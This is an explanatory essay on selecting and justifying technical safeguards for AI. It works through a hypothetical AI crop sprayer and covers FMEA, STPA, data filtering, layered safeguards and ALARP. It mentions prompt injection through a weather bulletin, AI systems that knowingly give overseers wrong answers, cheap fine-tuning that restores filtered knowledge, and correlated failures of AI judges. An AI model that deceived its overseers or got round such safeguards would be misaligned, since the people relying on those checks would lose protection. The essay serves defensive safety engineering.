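# Choosing and justifying technical safeguards for AI systems

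## What is a technical safeguard, and what does justifying one involve?

A technical safeguard is a measure in the design of an AI system, or in the machinery and software around it, that prevents a harm, makes it less likely or limits it. Examples include automatic brakes on a driverless car and a filter that stops a chatbot from giving instructions for making a nerve agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It sorts their safeguards by the stage at which they act. Some shape the model during development, for instance when developers remove dangerous material from its training data. Others restrain the model in use, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. The rest help people keep track of AI after its release, such as watermarks on AI-generated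 pictures. The report finds these measures useful but concludes that they do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in every context.

A designer who picks a safeguard must also justify it by explaining why they chose it over other measures, what shows that it works, and what can still go wrong. The readers of this justification may include a company's board, a regulator, or the people who will work next to the machine.

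A hypothetical driverless crop sprayer, built from ordinary technology, carries a tank of pesticide and a long boom of nozzles. It steers by camera and takes instructions through a language model, so a farmer can type "do the lower field before it rains" and get a route and a dose. The sprayer can hit a worker, kill a fawn lying in the crop, or poison a stream. A stranger can hijack it, or its owner can tell it to spray people.

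### Hazard, risk and safeguard

Most of the vocabulary is older than modern AI. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, set out much of it in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. That definition doesn't mention animals, so the fawn would have to count as part of the environment or as somebody's property. A designer who cares about the fawn for its own sake needs a definition that treats injury to an animal as a harm in itself.

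A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. The full tank is a hazard, and so is a steering program that fails to detect people standing in shade. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC divide the likelihood into how often someone is exposed to the hazard, how often the dangerous event happens, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once it does. A safeguard can act on any of these parts. Keeping workers out of the field on spraying days reduces exposure. With a better camera, the sprayer drives at undetected people less often, and a lower speed gives them more time to step aside.

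Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and it is almost never zero. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", and they warn that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. They prefer terms that avoid the adjective, such as "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

Many safeguards work by bringing the system to a safe state, a condition in which it does no harm. For the sprayer, this means standing still with the nozzles shut. If it stops with the nozzles open, it will soak one patch of ground, and stopping halfway across a road is unsafe even with the nozzles shut.

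Technical safeguards are only one way to reduce risk. ISO/IEC also count training, supervision, the organisation of work and instructions for users as risk reduction measures. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary European Union code for developers of the most capable models, likewise lists governance measures separately from safety and security measures. For example, a valve that closes within ten metres of water is a technical safeguard, while a clause in the sales contract that forbids spraying that close to water is a rule. The rule helps only if the operator reads it, remembers it and chooses to obey. ISO/IEC do not accept instructions as a substitute for protective design, because users might not follow them.

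Some safeguards are only partly technical. Samwald and colleagues list restricting a model to vetted users as a safety measure, which requires both a login system and a person to decide who gets access. Anyone who relies on this measure needs evidence about the person as well as the software.

### Accident, attack, misuse and side effect

The sprayer can cause harm in four ways. In an accident, the system fails without anyone intending it to. In an attack, someone interferes with the system to make it do something its operator does not want. In misuse, someone uses the working system through its ordinary controls to do harm. A side effect is harm to animals or the environment from a system that is working normally.

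Neighbouring fields use "misuse" and "safety" differently. ISO/IEC use "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for predictable human behaviour that the supplier did not intend, such as a tired worker riding on the sprayer's frame to save a walk. This behaviour is not malicious, so an injury to that worker counts as an accident. Bengio and colleagues use "safety" for protection against both malfunctions and malicious use, while *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) reserves it for unintended harm and uses "security" for deliberate harm.

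Lin and colleagues want to draw the line by intent because the two sides call for different tools, as an example from computer networks shows. Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message by a public formula. Bob repeats the calculation on the message he receives. If noise has garbled it, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. A 32-bit checksum misses a randomly scrambled message about once in four billion times. But if an adversary, Eve, deliberately alters the message, she can replace the checksum with one calculated for the altered version, which will pass Bob's check every time. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key shared only with Bob. The checksum is the same in both cases, but its failure rate rises from about one in four billion to 100%. A safeguard's failure rate therefore means little without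 a description of the errors or attacks it was measured against.

Ordinary testing does much to protect against accidents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, argues that standard engineering practice can drastically reduce risk where there is no adversary. Nobody arranges the dust, the low sun and the stooping workers to exploit the camera's blind spot. If the sprayer meets them in trials about as often as it will on farms, its failure rate in trials is a fair estimate of its failure rate in use. The estimate depends heavily on that match, so trials in June are poor evidence of how the sprayer will perform in November.

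An attacker looks for the conditions under which a safeguard fails, and one weakness in ten thousand is enough, so average performance under typical conditions is the wrong measurement. The designer needs a threat model, which describes who might cause harm on purpose, with what skill and means, and by what route. Samwald and colleagues give a concrete one for outside attackers who do not work for a state. It assumes the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million, their own attack infrastructure and no existing access to the target. The evidence for judging the safeguard is then a record of what happened when a red team, meaning people or programs asked to defeat it, tried to break in with comparable means. The fact that a sprayer has never been hijacked is weak evidence that it is secure, because attackers may never have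 tried.

Neither kind of evidence covers misuse. When the owner types an order to spray the people at the gate, the camera and brakes work, the network is secure, and the owner has the password. The risk then depends on whether the machine will carry out a harmful order, and how much persistence or clever wording that takes.

Shah and colleagues first check whether a model has a dangerous ability, since a model without it needs no safeguard against that misuse. If the model has the ability, they add safeguards and have a red team from the developer's own staff try to misuse it, stopping short of real harm. They warn that an outsider could succeed even if the red team fails, because the outsider may try much harder. To compensate, they give the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

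The same safeguard can need more than one kind of evidence. Suppose the sprayer shuts its nozzles whenever the camera detects a person. Field trials with workers are good evidence that this prevents accidents, but they don't test what happens when an owner tapes over the camera or prompts the language model to switch the detector off.

Side effects are easy to miss because they can occur while the machine works as intended. A sprayer can follow its route, deliver the right dose and log a successful day while the wind carries pesticide into a stream. A fawn lying still in tall wheat triggers no alarm if nobody built the camera system to detect fawns. Fault reports and break-in attempts won't reveal such harm, and the victims cannot complain, so someone has to measure outside the system by sampling the water or searching the field. Samwald and colleagues include the environment and "non-human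 welfare" among the examples developers should draw on when they list a model's risks.

Misalignment fits awkwardly into this scheme. Shah and colleagues use the word for an AI system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, in a very broad sense of "knowingly". Their example is a system that gives its overseers confident answers that withstand scrutiny, although it has the information that they are wrong. Lin and colleagues treat misaligned objectives as a safety problem, on the accident side of their line, because no human intends the harm. But ordinary tests are weak evidence about such a system, so Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider. That seems right as far as evidence goes, because a designer has to test for misalignment more as one would for an attack, even though it starts as an accident.

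Real incidents also mix the categories. Lin and colleagues point out that a hijacked vehicle can crash, so a security breach can cause physical injury. For the sprayer, the same instruction, "Spray the footpath at noon," is misuse if the owner types it to hurt walkers but an attack if a stranger hides it in a weather bulletin that the language model reads.

Official European checklists for designers have covered most of this for some years. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of independent experts set up by the European Commission, published *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) with a trial checklist that included a question about risks to animals. The final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), covers faults, attacks, malicious use, human safety and damage to the environment, including energy use. It has no separate question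 about animals, but includes them among the "other sentient beings" whom designers should regard as stakeholders. The list is a tool for self-assessment, and the group does not guarantee that a system assessed with it is trustworthy.

### What a full justification contains

Justifying a safeguard requires an argument, not just answers to a checklist. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the formal version, a safety case, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing case otherwise. The case must also address outcomes, so a developer who reports running the best available tests must explain why passing them means that the risk is low enough.

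Suppose the sprayer's maker wants to protect streams. The justification should specify a harm that a laboratory can measure, such as pesticide reaching a stream at a concentration that kills insect larvae, because "environmental damage" is too vague to test for. The maker should then describe the chosen safeguard, such as a valve that shuts the nozzles when they are within ten metres of any stream on the machine's map.

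The next element is the alternatives that the maker rejected. A camera that recognises water might detect ditches that no map shows, but it could miss a stream under reeds. A warning in the manual costs little but depends entirely on the operator. There is little published guidance on this element. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, with no separate place for rejected options. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to justify a substitute when they depart from a listed security measure, which is a narrower request. ISO/IEC come closest, saying that a standard that offers several ways to reduce a risk should show how to determine the most appropriate one. Without a comparison of the options, a reader cannot tell whether the maker reduced the risk as far as was reasonably achievable or just chose the cheapest valve.

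Justifying a safeguard requires evidence about whether it reduces the harm, as well as whether it operates as designed. For example, a valve that shuts off a sprayer near a stream may close on time in every logged trial, yet drifting spray may still poison the water. Downstream water samples, taken on both windy and calm days, would help show whether the stream is protected. Evidence about harm is scarce for general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues call the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across diverse real uses a key challenge for policymakers, and add that developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

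The maker then sets out the residual risk. Here it would include ditches missing from the map, drift on sudden gusts, and leaks from the tank, which a valve on the nozzles can't stop. Samwald and colleagues ask for the same candour about AI models, where a safeguard's drawbacks can be less obvious. For example, training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour harder to detect later.

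Last, the justification includes the conditions under which it expires. Under the code, developers describe the foreseeable conditions in which their reasoning "would no longer hold", and they update their report if one of them occurs. In Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case, the developer allows for one year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and in the software around it, and must write a new case once that margin is used up. The sprayer's valve argument depends on a recent map, a particular nozzle and pesticide, wind below some limit, and nobody being able to move the streams on the map. If a software update lets the language model edit the map at a user's request, the argument fails immediately, even if the valve still works perfectly.

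## How does a designer get from possible harms to a set of measures?

A justification can only cover harms that somebody has thought of, so the sprayer's maker starts by searching for possible harms. Engineers have several established methods for this. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a machine part by part, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines the commands that people and software give, and threat modelling starts from a person who wants to do harm. Each finds sprayer hazards that the other two tend to miss.

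### Failure modes and effects analysis

An FMEA begins with a list of the system's parts, or of the steps in a process. For each part or step, the analyst writes down how it could fail, why, what would follow and how anyone would notice. The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, where a high detection score usually means the failure is hard to notice. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), a study of safety engineering methods for machine learning, explains that the team uses this number to decide which failures to deal with first.

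Here are three rows for the sprayer, with invented scores:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust clouds the camera lens, and the sprayer misses a worker | 9 | 5 | 4 | 180 |
| A nozzle valve sticks open at the end of a row | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |
| A tank seal perishes and leaks into the yard drain overnight | 7 | 3 | 9 | 189 |

The leaking seal scores slightly higher than the clouded lens, mostly because nobody watches a parked machine. The ranking is rough, since multiplying the scores can place a nuisance above a fatal failure. A failure that kills someone (10) but is rare (2) and easy to notice (2) scores 40, while a nuisance that scores 4 on everything gets 64. A sensible team checks the severity scores on their own before trusting the multiplied scores.

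Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is good at finding component failures, such as a failed seal, because the analyst has to fill in a row for every part. But it often misses harm that occurs when nothing has failed.

### System-theoretic process analysis

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed STPA with such accidents in mind. Mylius (2025) sets out its four stages in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*.

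The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. For the sprayer, the losses might be an injured person, a poisoned stream and a dead fawn. One hazard is that the machine moves while someone is in front of the boom.

The designer next draws a diagram of who controls what. The farmer instructs the language model, the language model sends a route and a dose to the driving software, and the driving software turns the wheels and opens the nozzles. Arrows in the other direction show the feedback each controller receives, such as camera images or flow meter readings.

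In the third stage, the analyst takes every command in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Take the command to stop:

- The driving software doesn't give it, because the camera missed a worker in the shade.
- The software gives it where stopping is itself dangerous, such as halfway across a road.
- The command comes too late for the boom to halt in time.
- The stop lasts for the wrong length of time, and the sprayer sets off again while the worker is still there.

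The last stage is to work out how each of these could happen. The sprayer might set off too soon because the worker knelt to tie a bootlace and dropped out of sight behind the crop. The software treats "no person in view" as "no person in the field", so the sprayer drives on, even though the camera, brakes and software all worked as specified. The analyst can turn this scenario into a requirement that once the sprayer has stopped for a person, it stays still until someone on the spot releases it. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers that learn their behaviour by trial and error, counts writing such requirements as a fifth step.

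The same procedure reveals a subtler hazard when the farmer asks the system to "do the lower field before it rains". The language model sets a high speed to meet the deadline. The nozzle controller then raises the pressure so that each square metre still gets its dose, and higher pressure makes finer droplets, which drift further. Pesticide reaches the stream even though nothing has failed, so an FMEA would have no failure to list.

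An analyst using STPA can miss the leaking seal, though. In principle the seal belongs in the last stage, as a fault in the machine under control, but nobody gives commands to a parked sprayer, so nothing in the diagram leads the analyst to it.

### Threat modelling

Neither analysis deals well with a person who wants the harm to happen, since a designer using an FMEA can't score the likelihood of an attack the way they score the likelihood that a rubber seal will degrade.

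Threat modelling starts with people, their goals and the ways they could pursue those goals. For misuse of advanced AI, Shah and colleagues say it should produce realistic accounts of the most plausible routes to harm and the damage expected from each. The developer uses these accounts to identify which abilities to test the model for.

Suppose the farm dismisses a contractor and forgets to cancel his password. He wants revenge and knows the control software, so he logs in from home and moves the field boundary forty metres east. The next morning, the machine sprays the neighbour's beehives. Every part works, and every command is correct for the map the software holds. The maker could guard against this by having passwords expire or by requiring someone standing at the machine to confirm any change to the boundary, rather than by fitting a better camera or a tougher seal.

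All these methods depend on the list of harms the analyst starts with. A camera designed to detect people hasn't failed when it misses a fawn, so no row of the FMEA covers the fawn. An STPA covers it only if somebody included dead animals in the list of losses.

### Trials of the methods

There isn't much evidence on which method finds more problems. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people who used STPA on safety-critical software were on average 12% more effective than people who used FMEA, but took about 22 minutes longer. A comparison led by Sulaman, of Lund University, applied both methods to the same forward-collision avoidance system and found that they "deliver similar analysis results". The case for STPA as the better method is therefore weak, but there is a stronger case for using more than one method, since they miss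 different things. Some companies have done so for years. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the driverless-car company using FMEA and STPA alongside fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Waymo valued STPA for finding dangerous interactions between components that are not obvious in advance.

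The methods also work on systems whose inner workings nobody understands well. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image system, after workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 industry experts. The analyses covered how developers prepare the training data, how the model works with other models, and how artists use the result. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. The study found a broad range of possible failures and hazards, including social ones, without detailed information about the model.

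Developers of the most capable models have been slow to adopt anything this systematic. Mylius reviewed their published safety frameworks in 2025 and found mentions of workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no structured method for finding hazards. Mylius also applied STPA to a published plan for supervising an untrusted AI agent inside an AI company, and found possible causes of failure that a less structured analysis could miss. STPA need not take much staff time. In a pilot at Google that Mylius cites, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. The analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the outset.

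*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a larger trial, which analysed a generic AI company that lets a coding agent change its own codebase. The team decided against FMEA because it catalogues the failures of individual components, and they wanted to find risks that come from how components interact. Their STPA examined, among other commands, the order to shut down an instance of the agent. A correct order can come too late to prevent damage if the warning sits in a queue or approval takes too long. The team also used a related method to check published safety frameworks for gaps, and found that the public record named someone with authority to expand the use of a model, but no counterpart with authority to reduce it.

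No test of the model alone would reveal problems like these. But Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not check whether the hazards occur at any real company. They also expect that other analysts with the same sources would draw a different diagram and get a different list. This variation is a weakness if a company presents its list as complete.

AI tools now do some of this work, which adds another system to analyse. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted tool for hazard analysis. The hazards include a tampered system description that steers the results, and a report that goes out while the tool's own checks still show errors.

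### Design first, then guards, then warnings

After listing the hazards, a designer can look for measures in the order given in ISO 12100, the international standard on the design of safe machinery. The designer first tries to remove the hazard or reduce the risk through the design itself, then adds guards and other protective devices, and only then turns to information for users, such as warnings and manuals.

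An earlier version of the standard (ISO, 2003) explains that safe design ranks first because measures built into a machine's own characteristics are likely to remain effective, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding may fail or be violated" and people may not follow instructions. The ranking has lasted. The summary of a 2025 draft revision in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a page from a seller of standards, still lists safe design, safeguarding and information for use.

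If pesticide could reach a worker's skin or lungs, the maker should first ask whether the machine needs to carry pesticide at all. A mechanical hoe would eliminate this hazard, but its blades would introduce others that need a new analysis. If the crop needs a chemical, the maker can choose a less toxic one and put the nozzles under hoods close to the ground so that little spray rises to face height. Spring-closed valves can stop the spray if the power fails.

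The maker then adds protective devices. A camera shuts the nozzles when it detects a person, and a bumper bar does the same on contact. Finally, the maker deals with the remaining risks by putting signs at the field gate, training the workers, and telling them what to wear and how long to stay out after spraying. Signs are the cheapest of these measures, so it is always tempting to start with them.

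ISO 12100 is narrower than the sprayer's maker needs because it does not cover risks to domestic animals, property or the environment, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO 12100:2010*. The ranking of measures still seems to apply, and it matters even more for victims such as fawns, which can't read warning signs.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets out a similar order in its rules on risk management (European Commission, *Article 9*). Article 9(5) applies to high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest safety requirements. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through the system's design and development. Where appropriate, they add mitigation and control measures for risks they cannot eliminate. They also give information to the organisations that will use the system and, where appropriate, train them. The remaining risk must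 be acceptable, which raises the separate question of how much protection is enough.

The first two steps are harder to tell apart in software than in machinery. Writing a filter is ordinarily called designing the system, so a provider could describe almost any safeguard as a design measure. Rather than rely on the label, the designer should go back to ISO's reason for the ranking and ask whether a measure would keep working if somebody ignored it, broke it or tried to get round it.

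### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a general-purpose model's training data is the closest equivalent to building a machine without the blade. A filter that checks the model's answers is more like a guard over the blade. If the order of preference holds for AI, filtering the training data should be more durable than filtering the answers.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). For some models, they removed all training documents that a keyword list linked to biological threats. In a milder version, a small AI classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The stricter filter removed a little over 8% of the documents in the main training stage, and the classifier used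 less than 1% as much computing as training did. The filtered models did much worse on biology questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities.

They then tried to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text.

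But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. None of the defenses O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the information. They note, however, that if a search tool can find the information, a person could too, so the model may add little.

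*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in computing, provided that the attacker has the skill and a suitable set of documents. The paper's own experiments used models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, with up to 3 billion parameters. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected their performance on other tasks. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 at most.

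So filtering is far more durable than the alternatives, which are very weak, but undoing it still takes few resources.

Several groups have looked for stronger measures. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, their filtered model handled medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models. The token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, which addresses the worry that a model ignorant of a subject might not learn to refuse questions about it.

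In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by using some of the removed documents, at regular intervals during training, to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 20 times as much fine-tuning text to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one as with filtering alone. The amount rose from 0.1 million tokens to 2.1 million, which is still only about as much text as twenty books. The result is promising, but it concerns relative difficulty on small models and a proxy subject, and it doesn't show that the method would stop a determined attacker.

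Removing knowledge from a model also takes it away from people who need it for good purposes, such as vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose training a model to store its knowledge of each sensitive subject in a separate, removable module. The developer can then keep the virology module for a vetted laboratory and remove it for everyone else. In tests with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as never training on that subject.

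Some dangers are hard to remove by filtering training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, which overlaps heavily with defensive security work, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. For an AI agent that uses tools, it may be better to limit what the agent can do with information. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find hazards and setting fixed limits on which data may flow where, so that certain leaks are impossible whatever the model does.

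Design still comes first, as in machine safety, if anyone can download a model's weights, the files that hold its parameters. An attacker can easily delete a filter on the model's answers, but restoring knowledge that was filtered out of the training data takes some effort. Even so, filtering the data is less permanent than leaving a blade out of a machine. If the model stays on the developer's servers, outsiders have less opportunity to retrain it, and the main gap is information that arrives through the prompt or a search tool. The data filter leaves that gap open and a filter on answers covers it, so the developer has good reason to use both.

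### Layered safeguards and common-cause failure

Using both is an example of layered safeguards, where several measures address the same harm and each can catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual reason for layering, that no single technique makes AI safe enough on its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains, however, that "nobody says what a layer is worth", meaning how much adding one helps.

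Suppose three layers each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's misses come from one shared cause that defeats all three layers at once. On the sprayer, this could be thick dust that blinds the camera, the laser scanner and the heat sensor together. Each layer's miss rate is still 10%, with 2 percentage points from the shared cause and 8 from independent causes. The combined miss rate is then about 0.02 + 0.08³ = 0.0205, or 2%, which is about twenty times the rate for fully independent layers.

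Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, since 0.02 + 0.08⁴ is still about 2%. The maker would do better to address the dust. If dust caused only a tenth of each layer's misses, three layers would let through about 1.1%.

Engineers call this kind of event a common-cause failure, and they call the one-fifth share in the example the beta factor. Real AI safeguards can have a much higher beta factor. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that inspect an AI agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. In the simple model above, this corresponds to a shared cause behind nearly half of each judge's misses. A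 layer of fixed rules, which matched patterns in the text without using an AI model, missed 13.4% on its own. Combined with one AI judge, it missed 1.3%, about what independence predicts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that see the same input. If the layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of cases, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

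*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When ρ is zero, only the simple product remains. For Yang's two judges, ρ is about 0.43. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven layered safeguards around a language model. Wherever their measurements were precise enough to tell, more attacks got through than they had predicted from testing each safeguard separately.

A designer can look for shared causes of failure by listing everything each layer depends on, including its sensors, power supply, map, base model, training data, and the people who set its thresholds. Anything listed under two layers might cause both to fail. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that layers rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or learned component doesn't defeat them all.

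In AI products, a common suspected cause of shared failures is using one base model for both the assistant and the filter that checks it. If an odd phrasing gets a dangerous request past the assistant, it may also get the request past the filter. Buying the filter from another company is only a partial remedy, because the judges in Yang's test came from different vendors and still missed many of the same cases. Some cases may be hard for any judge, and Yang could not separate that effect from a weakness that the models share. Software engineers met this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recalls an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs were written independently to the same specification. People with similar training made similar mistakes in the same hard places, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance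 would predict.

Shared causes can also be organisational. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, the same policies set the agent's permissions, the requirements for code review and the thresholds for alarms. If those policies loosen over time under pressure to work faster, all the layers weaken together. Shah and colleagues similarly want the red team to be separate from the people who build the safeguards, because a single team would bring the same blind spots to both jobs.

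The list of dependencies gives the designer suspicions to test by running all the layers on the same cases and counting the cases that get past every layer. Testing each layer alone can mislead. When Yang added extra rules to the rule layer, that layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referral to a human as a miss. Yet the extra rules caught nothing that had previously slipped past the rule layer and any three of the judges together. For the sprayer, this means the designer should judge a new sensor by whether it detects the people the camera misses in dust.

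A good result for two layers together holds only for the kinds of cases tested. Yang's rule layer missed 52.9% of actions in a test set from a field it was not written for, even without an attacker. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them and then try to get it past the judge, so Yang warns against treating the near-independence of the two layers as protection against a deliberate attack.

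## How much protection is enough?

Every extra layer of protection costs money, and no number of layers eliminates the risk, so the sprayer's maker needs a rule for when to stop adding them. Regulators and companies use several such rules, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine.

The simplest standard is a fixed limit on risk, such as a maximum yearly chance of death for anyone near the sprayer. British safety law mostly requires instead that risk be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so the maker must add a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The maker could also compare the sprayer with the tractor it replaces, or with the state of the art in the industry. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models mostly use capability thresholds, naming in advance the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without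 stronger safeguards.

### Fixed limits

Some of the best-known limits come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which first published its approach for nuclear power stations in 1988. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extends it to other work. The highest tolerable risk of death per year is 1 in 1,000 for most workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE treats a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups. A risk between these limits is "tolerable", meaning that society will live with it for the sake of the benefits as long as it is properly controlled.

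These limits cap the risk to each person, not the risk from each machine. Suppose each sprayer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone each year. If one farmhand is the only person who ever goes near it, his risk is a tenth of the limit for workers. A farmhand who works alone among twenty sprayers faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 500, which is over the limit however useful the sprayers are. But if a thousand walkers share the risk from one sprayer equally, each faces a risk of only 1 in 10 million, even though the sprayer is still just as likely to kill someone.

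A limit on individual risk doesn't reflect how many people are exposed, so Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if it expects such an accident more often than once in 5,000 years.

Most British industries do much better than the limits require. HSE admits that the limits "rarely bite", because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. It published them to explain its own decisions, not as targets for companies, but industry uses them widely. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues object to how companies apply such targets in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

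### As low as reasonably practicable

In practice, ALARP decides most cases. The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. One judge described weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner could leave out a measure only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE reads this as a deliberate bias towards safety that should grow with the risk, so a company may have to spend more on a measure than its benefit is worth.

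HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that inspectors decide the great majority of cases by looking at established good practice. They use cost-benefit analysis for complex or novel hazards, and a pesticide sprayer that takes instructions through a language model is novel.

Suppose the maker has sold 1,000 sprayers, each with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing someone. That is an expected 0.1 deaths per year across the fleet. A new sensor would halve the risk for ten years, preventing 0.05 deaths per year, or half a death in total. If preventing a death is worth £2.5 million, the benefit is

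0.05 × 10 × £2.5 million = £1.25 million,

or £1,250 per machine. The maker then multiplies this by a disproportion factor, the ratio of cost to benefit above which the cost counts as grossly disproportionate. With a factor of three, the sensor is required unless it costs more than £3,750 per machine.

All these figures are invented, but a factor of three is realistic. HSE has no formula for the factor, but its nuclear inspectors use a starting factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. A factor of 10 would raise the sprayer's limit to £12,500.

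HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* lets the maker discount future safety benefits by up to 1.5% per year, which lowers the limit to about £3,500. Savings count against the cost, so if a £4,000 sensor also saves £600 of pesticide, its net cost is £3,400 and the maker has to fit it. Prevented injuries also count as benefits.

The checklist also covers uncertainty. Suppose the sensor costs £6,000, 1.6 times the £3,750 limit, but the sprayer's estimated risk could be wrong by a factor of three. HSE would not find the calculation compelling, because the true risk could easily be high enough to justify the sensor. The maker would need to show that the estimate was already cautious.

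Two other rules make ALARP stricter than an ordinary business calculation. HSE ignores whether a particular company can afford a measure, so a start-up has to meet the same standard as a large manufacturer. And when several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. Suppose a £500 sensor cuts the sprayer's risk by 40% and a £3,000 sensor cuts it by 50%. HSE compares each option with the present situation, and both pass, so the maker must buy the £3,000 one. A maker could reasonably object that the extra £2,500 buys only £250 of extra benefit, a ratio of ten to one, which is hard to reconcile with a factor of three.

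In a 2025 review, Britain's rail regulator, ORR, found that the rail industry was inconsistent in how it tested whether a measure was reasonably practicable.

### Comparison with the old machine and with other makers

A rule that a new machine must be at least as safe as what it replaces is easy to explain, and accident records are often available for comparison. It is harder to choose what to compare the machine with. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds driverless cars to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. That is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

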